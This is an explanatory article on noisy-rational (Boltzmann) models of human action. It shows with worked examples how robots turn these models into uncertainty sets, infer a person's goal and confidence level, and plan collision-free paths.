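# Uncertainty over human actions from models of bounded rationality, and its use in safe robot planning

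## What is a noisy-rational model of a person?

A robot that works among people has to predict what they will do next and estimate how wrong that prediction may be. It can do both with a noisy-rational model, in which a person usually takes actions that serve some goal, sometimes takes poor ones, and rarely takes very poor ones. The model assigns a probability to each action the person might take. The robot can use these probabilities to compute an uncertainty interval, a range of actions or positions that should contain the true one with a stated probability, and then plan a route that avoids that range.

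In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) work through the example of a small quadcopter that has to cross a room in which someone is walking. The floor is a square with sides of 3.66 metres. The person walks at about 1 metre per second, while the quadcopter can fly at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction. It must stay out of a 30-centimetre square centred on the person at every altitude, so it cannot fly over them.

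A simple approach is for the robot to plan around a single predicted path. If the person seems to be heading for the door, the robot predicts a straight line to the door and flies around that line. This is efficient while the prediction holds, but it makes no allowance for a person who changes course, such as the one Fisac and colleagues describe avoiding a coffee spill.

The opposite answer is to guard against everything the person could physically do. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Bajcsy, 2019) shows the result as a forward reachable set, which contains all the positions the person could reach by a given time. For someone who can turn instantly, this set is a circle whose radius is walking speed multiplied by time. At 1 metre per second, the radius is 3 metres after three seconds. A person standing in the middle of the room above could reach any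 corner within about 2.6 seconds, in which time the quadcopter moves about 65 centimetres along a wall. A robot that had to stay outside the circle would soon have no space left to move in.

A noisy-rational model falls between the two. It spreads probability over the whole circle but puts most of it in the direction of the person's goal.

### The formula

The *state* x is what the model tracks at one moment, here the person's position on the floor. An *action* u is what the person does in the next time step, such as a step in some direction. The *reward* is a number that measures how well an action serves the person's aims. The *action value* Q(x,u) is the total reward the modelled person can expect from taking action u in state x, including reward from later steps. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *prior* is a probability distribution before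 some evidence or thinking is taken into account, and a *posterior* is the distribution afterwards.

With these, the noisy-rational model is one line:

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x,u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x,u′))

The left side is the probability that the person takes action u in state x. On the right, the exponential turns each action value into a positive weight. The sum runs over all actions u′ available to the person, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the modelled person favours better actions. Many authors call the model Boltzmann-rational because the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

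For the walker, Fisac and colleagues take the reward to be minus the distance walked. The action value is then minus the length of the next step, minus the distance that remains to the goal after it. Suppose the goal is 5 metres ahead and the person can take a one-metre step forwards, left, right or back. The action values are −5, −6.1, −6.1 and −7 metres, and the formula gives these probabilities:

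| β (per metre) | Forwards | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

At β = 0 the goal has no influence and the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best action tends to 1, so the modelled person always optimises perfectly in the limit. For any positive, finite β, every action has a nonzero probability. A robot required to take zero risk under this model would therefore have to avoid the person's whole reachable set again. To benefit from the model, the robot has to decide which small probabilities to ignore.

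### Why an exponential?

Plenty of formulas would make better actions more likely, so the exponential needs a reason. The usual one treats thinking as costly. Suppose that a person who did not think at all would act on some default policy q, the prior, and that moving away from q takes effort. The objective in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) accordingly has two terms, an expected utility and an information cost to subtract from it:

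F(P) = Σ P(u)Q(x,u) − (1/β) Σ P(u) log(P(u)/q(u))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when P equals q. To find the best policy, add a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each P(u) to zero:

Q(x,u) − (1/β)[log(P(u)/q(u)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for P(u) gives

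P(u) = q(u) exp(βQ(x,u)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since F is concave, this is its maximum. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) has the same solution for a general prior policy. If the default is random choice, q(u) is the same for every action and cancels, which leaves the formula above. The quantity 1/β is then a price: how much expected reward a further unit of information has to bring in before it is worth the effort.

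This counts as bounded rationality because the person does as well as possible under a limit on thinking. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), an agent with scarce resources for deliberation can move only a limited number of bits away from its prior policy. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search procedure that behaves this way. The agent draws options at random from the prior, accepts each with a probability that depends on its utility, and stops when it accepts one, without ever comparing them all. In a simulation with a million options, the number the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to the rationality coefficient, while the utility it obtained rose more and more slowly. On this reading, a person with a low β is one who stopped searching after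 considering few options.

This interpretation is useful even if walkers do not carry out such a search, because it shows that the model covers the errors of someone who pursues a fixed aim imperfectly. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use the model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* but caution that it does not describe learning or exploration. For example, a model with a fixed β and fixed action values does not capture how a visitor gets better at finding their way around a building. The model also does not cover mistakes that are consistently biased in one direction.

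The formula can also be derived without assuming anything about effort. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, requires that better actions have higher probability, and that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions be a function ψ(d) of only the difference d between their values. With three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials. Pitis offers this as a rule for designing artificial agents, and it is less reliable as a description of people. The condition on ratios is a version of what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it fails when some actions are near-duplicates of one another. For example, if a designer gives the model one heading towards the left-hand door and two almost identical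 headings towards an equally attractive right-hand door, the model makes the right-hand door about twice as likely as the left, only because more headings lead to it.

### Where the model comes from

Efforts to build limits on thinking into the theory of choice go back to the economist Herbert Simon. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), a draft for the RAND Corporation, proposed a model for "organisms of limited computational ability". In the 1955 journal version, a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon estimated that in two chess positions a procedure of this kind cut about 10²⁴ legal continuations to fewer than 100 lines of play. The noisy-rational model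 is also meant to account for limits on thinking, but it does so with random noise, which Simon's procedure doesn't use.

The formula comes from psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weight as exp(βQ) gives the noisy-rational model. Luce's axiom is hard to check in its original form because, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out, this requires choice data for every possible menu of options, which most experiments cannot collect.

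Economists derived the same probabilities from a random utility model. In this model, the person always chooses the option with the highest utility, but the observer cannot see part of that utility and treats it as random. If the hidden parts are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities match Luce's rule exactly. The person makes no mistakes in this model, and the noise represents what the observer does not know. Fisac and colleagues take a similar view when they interpret β as confidence in the robot's model of the person.

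The best-known source for this model in machine learning is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the reward that would explain it. Ziebart and colleagues looked for the distribution over routes that matches the average features of the routes people took, without assuming anything else. In a world without chance events, each route's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

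Bajcsy lists this work among the sources of the noisy-rational formula, but the two are not quite the same. The 2008 formula scores whole routes. The formula for single actions appears in the paper as a rival, taken from earlier Bayesian work, and Ziebart and colleagues criticise it. Their example has three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin on the same road. Scoring routes gives each a third. Scoring actions splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. (Without chance events or discounting the discrepancy disappears if Q treats the person's later choices as noisy too, as it does in the version that Pitis derives. The walker's Q above assumes perfect choices after the first step.)

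Ziebart and colleagues tested both formulas on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The formulas were about equally good at predicting the route. The most likely route under the action formula shared 77.3% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 78.8% for the route formula and 72.4% for predicting the fastest road. They differed more in the probabilities they gave the drivers' routes. The average log probability was −7.91 under the action formula and −6.85 under the route formula, which, if the logarithms are natural, makes a typical route almost three times as probable under the route formula. This difference is more relevant to robot safety, because a robot's safety calculation uses the probabilities.

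### The units of β

Only the product βQ enters the formula, so a value of β is meaningful only when the units of Q are fixed. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. In the walking example Q is in metres, so β is in units of 1/metre. If the same distances are measured in centimetres, every action value grows a hundredfold, and a β of 1 has to become 0.01 to keep the predictions the same. If β stays at 1, a sideways step becomes more than 10⁴⁷ times less likely than a forward one, and the model predicts an almost perfect optimiser instead of a careless walker.

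The same fact limits what an observer can learn from a person's actions. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which uses the temperature (the inverse of β), explains that a highly rational agent with little to gain behaves just like a highly irrational one with a great deal to gain. If someone crosses a room in a crooked line, an observer cannot tell from the path alone whether they are inattentive or do not mind a detour.

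Values of β from different studies can be compared only if the rewards are on the same scale. The route formula of Ziebart and colleagues contains no β because the overall size of the reward weights has the same effect. To make the weights easier to interpret, they converted them to seconds by setting the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. They found that each extra road segment on a route was equivalent to adding about 1.4 seconds to the driving time.

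### What an explicit model offers, and what it costs

The main alternative is a predictor that learns from data alone, mapping a person's current state and past actions directly to future ones. Fisac and colleagues cite such predictors for arm movements, assembly work and driving. A noisy-rational model has far fewer unknowns to estimate. For the walker, they are a goal and β. For the taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts of road and turn types, and could train on a fifth of the usable trips and test on the remaining 7,403. However, the argument that noisy-rational models need little data rests mostly on their small number of parameters. The other models in the taxi study also chose routes by cost, so the study does not show how much less data a noisy-rational model needs than a predictor that does not represent goals.

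The other advantage is that an engineer can inspect the model's assumptions directly. The walker's reward penalizes only distance. Standing still therefore carries no penalty and has exactly the same action value as a step straight towards the goal, so the modelled person is as likely to pause as to take that step. If that seems unrealistic, the engineer can add a penalty for time. This kind of fault would be much harder to find in a large trained network.

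Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, compared an explicit planning model with language models on 18 written puzzles about which trophy a game-show player wanted. Their system used a language model only to translate the text into code, and it matched human readers' guesses better than a language model working alone. But those language models are long out of date, and agreeing with readers about an imaginary player doesn't show that the system can predict a real one.

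Someone has to supply the parts of the explicit model. Ying and colleagues note that planning models of this kind often need someone to specify in advance the world the person is planning in. Fisac and colleagues assume that the robot already has a suitable reward, either from earlier demonstrations or from its designers. If that reward leaves out the coffee spill, no value of β makes the detour around it a good action. Lowering β makes the detour more likely, but it also makes other poor actions more likely.

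The designer usually has to choose β as well. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents an algorithm for learning rewards from demonstrations, notes that this is true of most current Bayesian methods. The paper tests the effect of a wrong choice in small grid worlds, using simulated experts at four levels of rationality from random to optimal. The algorithm was trained on each expert with each of the four corresponding values of β. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality appeared to do less harm than overestimating it. For a robot near people, an underestimate also has the advantage of spreading the predictions wider.

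## How is an uncertainty interval over a person's next action computed?

Once the robot has a reward and a value of β, it can compute an uncertainty interval for the person's next action in five steps:

1. List the actions available to the person.
2. Compute the action value Q of each one.
3. Turn the values into probabilities with the noisy-rational formula.
4. Sort the actions from most to least likely.
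5. Add actions to the set in that order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ.

Here δ, the failure probability, is the chance that the person's true action falls outside the set. A 95% set has δ = 0.05.

### A worked example

Suppose a person stands at the origin, has a goal 5 metres due east, and can take a one-metre step in any of eight compass directions. Fisac and colleagues model a walker with the action value Q = −|u| − |x + u − g|, where x is the person's position, u is the step, and g is the position of the goal. A step north-east, for example, leaves the person 4.35 metres from the goal, so its value is −1 − 4.35 = −5.35.

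For β = 1, the weight of each heading is exp(Q). Dividing every weight by that of the best heading, east, simplifies the arithmetic without changing the probabilities. East then has a weight of 1, north-east and south-east 0.704 each, north and south 0.333 each, north-west and south-west 0.174 each, and west 0.135. The eight weights add up to 3.557, so the probability of east is 1/3.557, or 28.1%. The table gives the rest, along with results for β = 10 and β = 0.05, the fixed high-confidence and low-confidence settings that Fisac and colleagues used as baselines.

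| Heading | Q (metres) | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | −5.00 | 94.3% | 28.1% | 13.2% |
| North-east and south-east, each | −5.35 | 2.8% | 19.8% | 12.9% |
| North and south, each | −6.10 | 0.002% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| North-west and south-west, each | −6.75 | below 0.001% | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| West | −7.00 | below 0.001% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| **Headings in the 95% set** | | **3** | **7** | **8** |

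At β = 10, east alone falls just short of 95%, so the robot adds the next most likely headings, north-east and south-east, which are tied. This brings the total to 99.997%. At β = 1, the running total goes from 28.1% to 67.7%, 86.4% and then 96.2%, with only west left out. At β = 0.05, the seven headings other than west total only 88.1%, so the set has to include all eight.

Sorting the actions first makes the set as small as possible, because swapping any member for a less likely action would lower the total. O'Neill (2022), in *Smallest covering regions and highest density regions for discrete distributions*, shows that ties can leave several smallest sets. At β = 10, the two smallest sets are east with north-east and east with south-east, each totalling 97.2%. A robot that picked one of them would guard against a drift to one side and ignore an equally likely drift to the other. Including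 both tied headings avoids this but makes the set one heading larger.

The sets usually contain more probability than the target requires, because each action must be either included whole or left out. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) describes how to remove the excess by randomising. If the target is 50% and the most likely action has a probability of 60%, the procedure returns that action five times in six and an empty set otherwise, which gives exactly 50% on average. This makes sense for a classifier, but a robot given an empty set would not guard against any action, so for collision avoidance it is better to keep the whole action and exceed the target.

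The procedure's sets contain the person's next action 95% of the time in each situation, but only if the noisy-rational model's probabilities are correct. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) distinguishes this property from a weaker one, in which sets contain the truth 95% of the time on average over all situations. A robot using sets with only the weaker property could be right almost always in open corridors and wrong much more often at doorways.

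### Choosing the list of actions

The first step, listing the possible actions, affects every probability computed afterward. As in the earlier example of the two doors, adding near-duplicate actions to the list lowers the probability of the others. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes an alternative model that corrects for similarity between options.

If the designer in the eight-heading example adds two headings, one 15 degrees to each side of east, the probability of due north at β = 1 falls from 9.4% to 6.1%, although nothing about the person has changed. Spacing the headings evenly avoids this particular distortion.

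A finer list of actions describes the person's options better. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 actions, each a combination of speed and direction. With several people in the room, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. So whenever the camera detected that someone was standing still, the system gave that person's high-speed actions an extremely low value, which made the probability of those actions practically zero. This freed up space, but the set now excludes the possibility that a standing person suddenly strides off, however small δ is.

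When an action is a whole trajectory, the possible actions can't all be listed. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) predict two seconds of driving at a time. They generate a finite sample of plausible acceleration and steering profiles from simple polynomials and compute probabilities over that sample. The method therefore assigns no probability to a manoeuvre that resembles none of the profiles.

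### Continuous actions

If the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, the sum in the formula becomes an integral and each action has a probability density. One case has a simple solution. Suppose Q falls with the square of the deviation from the best action u\*:

Q(u) = −(u − u\*)²

The density is then proportional to exp(−β(u − u\*)²). A Gaussian distribution with variance σ² has a density proportional to exp(−(u − u\*)²/(2σ²)). The two are the same if σ² = 1/(2β), so the 95% interval is

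u\* ± 1.96/√(2β)

This gives ±0.44 at β = 10, ±1.39 at β = 1 and ±6.20 at β = 0.05, in the action's units. Because of the square root, quadrupling β halves the interval's width. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021), a study of motorway driving, finds that the noisy-rational model reduces to a Gaussian of this kind. A later section examines whether real driving follows a Gaussian.

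For other action values, the Gaussian can serve as an approximation. The usual method, the Laplace approximation, replaces Q near its peak with a parabola. If the second derivative of Q at the peak is −k, the variance is 1/(βk). A squared-deviation penalty has k = 2, which gives the formula above. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) derives the version for actions with several components, where a matrix of second derivatives replaces k. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) applies the method to human drivers, centring the Gaussian on the action a perfectly rational driver would take.

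For the walker, this approximation is accurate when β is large and poor when β is small. If the walker can head in any direction, a one-metre step at an angle of θ radians from due east leaves √(26 − 10 cos θ) metres to go. For small angles this is about 4 + 0.625θ², so k is 1.25. At β = 10 the approximate 95% interval is ±32 degrees, and the exact one is ±33 degrees. At β = 1 the approximate interval is ±100 degrees and contains only 82% of the probability, while the exact one is ±151 degrees. At β = 0.05 the approximation gives ±449 degrees, which is more than a full turn in each direction.

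The approximation fails at low β because it relies on the shape of Q near the peak. A careless walker often chooses actions far from the peak, where the walker's Q drops much more slowly than a parabola. The resulting interval is too narrow, and this error does the most harm when the person is hard to predict. A Gaussian also gives some probability to actions beyond the physical limits of a person or car. Hu and Fisac ignore the limits on the driver's actions when updating the robot's beliefs, but apply them when predicting how the car will move.

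An action with several components needs one more correction, because the probability that all the components fall within their ranges can be lower than the probability for each one. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) starts from Gaussian predictions of a driver's steering rate and acceleration, and trims each to a range that contains a stated probability. If the two are independent and each range contains 95%, both values fall within their ranges only about 90% of the time. Each range would have to contain about 97.5% for the pair to reach 95%.

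### Averaging over β and over goals

So far β and the goal have been known. In practice the robot has a belief b(β,g), a probability for each combination of β and goal g, which it updates as it watches the person. To get the probability of an action, it computes the probability under each combination and takes the weighted average:

P(u | x) = Σ b(β,g) P(u | x; β,g)

The robot then sorts and adds the probabilities as before. Lu and colleagues average over five values of β and, in one of their experiments, 21 possible goals. With 96 actions, this means computing 10,080 probabilities for one person's next step.

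Suppose the robot in the eight-heading example assigns equal probability to β values of 10, 1 and 0.05. East then has an average probability of 45.2% and west has 5.2%. The seven headings other than west add up to 94.8%, just under the target, so the 95% set contains all eight. West is included because the robot assigns a one-third chance to β = 0.05, at which the person is nearly unpredictable.

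Under the properly averaged distribution, a set of three headings contains 68.9% of the probability. Averaging the three values of β instead, which gives 3.68, and computing a single distribution at that β overstates the figure as 97.6%.

Nakamura and Bansal average β itself. They maintain a belief over a low and a high value of β, take the mean weighted by that belief, and divide the variance of the Gaussian prediction by the result. The prediction stays Gaussian, so a single range of actions still describes it, and β can vary smoothly between the two values. But when the robot is unsure which value is right, and so how far to trust its model, the method understates the spread, because the variance at the average β is always smaller than the average of the two variances.

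Averaging over goals can change the shape of the distribution as well as its width. Suppose β is 10 again, and the person is equally likely to be walking to a second goal 5 metres due west. East and west now have a probability of 47.2% each, the four diagonal headings 1.4% each, and north and south 0.002% each. The 95% set consists of two separate groups of three headings, one around east and one around west.

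A single interval describes this badly, because any unbroken range of headings that covers both groups has to include north or south, where the person almost certainly won't go. The average step is an even worse summary, because its length is zero, which implies that the person will stand still. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) give the everyday example of someone who may pass another person on the left or the right. They note that common approaches to safe control nevertheless assume a simple distribution such as a Gaussian.

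Averaging the predictions for two possible goals can give a distribution with only one peak. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) models a pedestrian with two possible goals, where the heading towards each has a Gaussian spread with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. Two equally weighted Gaussians with the same spread have two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so the goals would have to be more than 90 degrees apart, as seen by the pedestrian. At smaller angles, the most likely heading is halfway between the goals, even if there is nothing there to walk to.

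The result also depends on what the robot averages. For a driver who may prefer the left or the right lane, *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) gives each preference its own quadratic action value and takes a weighted mix of the two. This mix is also quadratic, so for any fixed weights it has a single peak, somewhere between the lanes. It suits a driver who is partly drawn to both lanes, but not one who has chosen a lane when the robot doesn't know which. In the walking example, an equal mix of the two action values raises the probability of a step north from 0.002% to 7.2%, because that step is a tolerable compromise between the goals.

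Some methods reduce the set to one interval anyway, because the safety calculation that follows needs a lower and an upper limit. Tian and colleagues average over three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20) and over whether the human driver leads or follows in the interaction. They discard unlikely trajectories, then guard against every control value between the lowest and highest that remain. If the remaining trajectories were a hard left and a hard right, the range would include driving straight on. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method somewhat more conservative. It can delay the robot, but the range still includes every action in the set.

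### Total probability or a cut-off

Tian and colleagues also differ from the five-step procedure by dropping every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less, regardless of the total probability dropped. Bansal and colleagues apply a similar rule to single actions. Their threshold is the action cut-off ε, which is not the same as the failure probability δ, because ε limits the probability of each discarded action, and the total probability can still be large if many actions are discarded.

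The table compares the two rules in the example with one goal.

| β | Headings in the 95% set | Probability outside it | Headings with a cut-off of 0.05 | Probability outside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.003% | 1 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 7 | 3.8% | 5 | 13.6% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0% | 8 | 0% |

At β = 1, the cut-off of 0.05 removes north-west, south-west and west, each of which has a probability just below 5%. The five remaining headings have a total probability of only about 86%, so reading the cut-off as a 5% failure probability would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost three.

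The effect of a cut-off also depends on the number of actions listed. With 96 evenly spaced headings instead of eight, even due east has a probability of only 2.3% at β = 1, so a cut-off of 0.05 would empty the set. The robot would then have no actions to guard against because the person had become harder to predict. To prevent this, ε has to be lower than one divided by the number of actions, which is the probability of each action under random choice. In the method of Tian and colleagues, low confidence should widen the set until it includes everything the driver could do. With their cut-off of 0.001, this requires fewer than 1,000 candidate trajectories.

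Bansal and colleagues accept these drawbacks because their method uses the probabilities only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, and then treats every action above the cut-off as equally possible. Even if the probabilities are wrong, for instance because the robot started with a poor guess about the goal, the set is still right as long as each action falls on the correct side of the cut-off. In their examples, a low cut-off made the predictions fairly insensitive to the initial guess, while too high a cut-off made them overly optimistic. The total-probability rule depends more on the exact probabilities, since an error in any of them changes the running total.

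A designer can keep the failure probability below a chosen δ by setting the cut-off ε to δ/n, where n is the number of actions. Each discarded action has a probability below δ/n, and fewer than n are discarded, so their total probability is below δ. For eight headings and δ = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.00625. At β = 1, this keeps all eight headings, one more than the 95% set.

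## How does a robot infer a person's goal and how far to trust its own model?

To average its predictions over β and over goals, the robot needs the belief b(β,g), which it gets by watching what the person does.

### Running the model backwards

The noisy-rational model gives the probability of an action when the goal is known. Bayesian inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to turn this around and get the probability of a goal once the robot has seen some actions. If the robot starts with a prior P(g) for each goal g, then after t actions

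P(g | u₁, …, uₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(u₁ | x₁; g) × … × P(uₜ | xₜ; g)

The sign ∝ means that the robot computes the right side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A goal's probability rises when the observed actions are more likely under that goal than under the others.

The walker with eight headings from the earlier example now has two equally likely goals, one 5 metres east and one 5 metres north. At β = 1, a walker going to the eastern goal starts with a step east 28.1% of the time, and one going to the northern goal does so 9.4% of the time. After a step east, the probability of the eastern goal is therefore 28.1/(28.1 + 9.4), or 75%. A step north-east brings the walker equally close to both goals, so the probabilities stay at 50% each.

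β determines how strongly a single step counts as evidence. At β = 10, the same step east raises the probability of the eastern goal to 99.998%, but only to 51.4% at β = 0.05. A robot that assumes too high a β can become almost certain of the wrong goal after one stray step.

To predict the next action, the robot averages over the goals again, using their updated probabilities. After one step east at β = 1, another step east has a probability of 28.5% under the eastern goal and 7.8% under the northern one. The overall probability of another step east is therefore 0.75 × 28.5% + 0.25 × 7.8%, or 23.3%. Before the person moved, the probability of a step east was 18.7%.

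### Comparison with human judgement

People make such inferences all the time, and *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether they do it in roughly this way. Participants watched animations of a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, moving across a 17 by 9 grid. The grid had three goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. In the first experiment, 16 people judged 99 animations in all. Each animation paused partway, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it.

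In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien, then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point.

The planning model gave each action a noisy-rational probability, with a penalty for distance. Standing still carried the same penalty as a step to the next square, whereas the walker in Fisac and colleagues' model can pause without penalty. Baker and colleagues combined the planning model with three different assumptions about goals, and compared the results with a simple rule based only on the last move. The table gives the correlation of each with people's average judgements.

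| Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whichever goal the last move pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single assumption did best in every case. When people judged an alien's path in progress, they allowed for the possibility that the alien would change its mind. After seeing an alien make the same detour from several starting points, they concluded that it meant to stop there.

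In the first experiment, the last-move rule came close to the best model because most paths pointed clearly to one goal. The rule and the model differed when the alien walked around the wall even though it had a gap. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap, so people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both equally well. The last-move rule gave A and B about equal probability. A robot that used only the person's current heading would miss this kind of evidence.

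These experiments are good evidence of how people interpret movement. They are weaker evidence of how often the method finds a real walker's true goal, because the experimenters designed the paths and the participants knew where the possible goals were.

In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal matched people best at β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals did so at β = 2. Both models were fit to the same paths, but a model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as noise, so it fits best with a lower β. A low β may therefore mean that the model lacks the right goal, not that the person is careless.

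### β as model confidence

Fisac and colleagues build on this point. They call β model confidence and have the robot estimate it continually from the person's movements. The robot works out each action from the change in the person's position, then updates its belief about β:

b′(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β̂) b(β̂)

The sum runs over all the values β̂ that the robot considers. The table applies this to the walker with a single goal 5 metres east, where the robot starts with equal belief in three values of β.

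| | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one step north | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.0001 |
| After one step east | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| After two steps east | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The robot's confidence in its model falls much faster than it rises. At β = 10, a step at right angles to the goal has a probability of about 1 in 60,000, so a single one nearly rules that value out. A step straight toward the goal is only about seven times as likely at β = 10 as at β = 0.05, so it takes several of them to build confidence. This asymmetry suits a robot that has to avoid collisions, but it also means that one error in tracking the person's position can destroy the robot's confidence.

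The belief about β then changes the uncertainty interval. After two steps east, the 95% set for the third step shrinks from all eight headings to east, north-east and south-east. After one step north, the set still contains all eight, and even the least likely has a probability of 8.5%.

In principle β can be any number from zero up, but the robot has to finish each update before the person moves on, so Fisac and colleagues use a grid of about ten values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. This places the values closer together at low β, where small changes affect the predictions more. In the walking example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 doubles the probability of a step east from 14% to 28%, but raising β from 9 to 10 increases it only from 92% to 94%. The lowest value on the grid matters most for safety because it limits how uncertain the robot can become.

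### Letting old evidence fade

A person who has just walked around a puddle may be predictable again a moment later, but with the update above, the robot would be slow to notice. Suppose the person takes one step north and then heads straight for the goal, and each straight step provides as much evidence as the first one did in the table. After three straight steps, the robot's belief that β = 10 is still only 0.6%. It rises above one half only after eight, by which time the person would have reached a goal 5 metres away.

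Fisac and colleagues deal with this by letting β change over time. Between observations, the robot shifts its belief slightly towards an equal split over all the values of β, which gives older observations less weight. If it replaces a tenth of its belief with an equal split before each new step (a rate chosen here for illustration), its belief in β = 10 reaches 75% after the same three steps.

Faster forgetting lets the robot recover sooner from a single swerve, but also discards evidence that this person tends to swerve. Baker and colleagues' model with changing goals involves the same trade-off. A higher assumed probability that the goal changes gives earlier moves less weight, and if the goal can change arbitrarily after every move, the model becomes the simple rule based only on the last move.

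Even without forgetting, a robot needs time to detect that its model has failed. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, analyses how quickly a robot could learn that a person is not behaving as modelled. In a bookstore example, the shortest possible time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. A person moving at 1 metre per second covers 0.9 to 2.7 metres in that time, while the robot is still relying on wrong predictions.

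The method also works with models that do not represent goals. Nakamura and Bansal apply it to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how cars will move. In one scene, a car enters a junction early while the cars around it stay behind the stop line. The network takes the neighbouring cars into account and predicts that this car will stay too. As soon as the car moves, the robot car lowers its confidence in the prediction and guards against a wider range of movements. Travelling at 21 metres per second, the robot car detects the possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line. Without the confidence estimate, it detects the danger only 5.83 metres before the line and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

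### Inferring the goal and β together

When neither the goal nor β is known, the robot can update its belief about both at once:

b′(β,g) = P(u | x; β,g) b(β,g) / Σ P(u | x; β̂,ĝ) b(β̂,ĝ)

The sum now runs over every combination of goal and β. Suppose the robot considers the eastern and northern goals and the same three values of β, and gives the six combinations equal probability. A step north then raises the probability of the northern goal to 86% and that of β = 10 to 60%. When the eastern goal was the only one on the robot's list, the same step reduced the probability of β = 10 to less than 0.01%. With the northern goal also on the list, the robot can explain the step as a purposeful move towards that goal.

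The joint belief also protects the robot when the true goal is missing from its list. If the person walks south, towards something the robot doesn't know about, a robot with β fixed at 1 can only compare how well its two goals explain the movement. Walking south is a poor way to go east but an even worse way to go north, so the probability of the eastern goal rises to 71% after one step, 84% after two and 90% after three, even though the person isn't approaching it.

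If the robot also infers β, then after three steps south it assigns a probability of only 58% to the eastern goal and 87% to β = 0.05. Neither goal explains the movement well, so the robot favors a low β, which spreads out its predictions.

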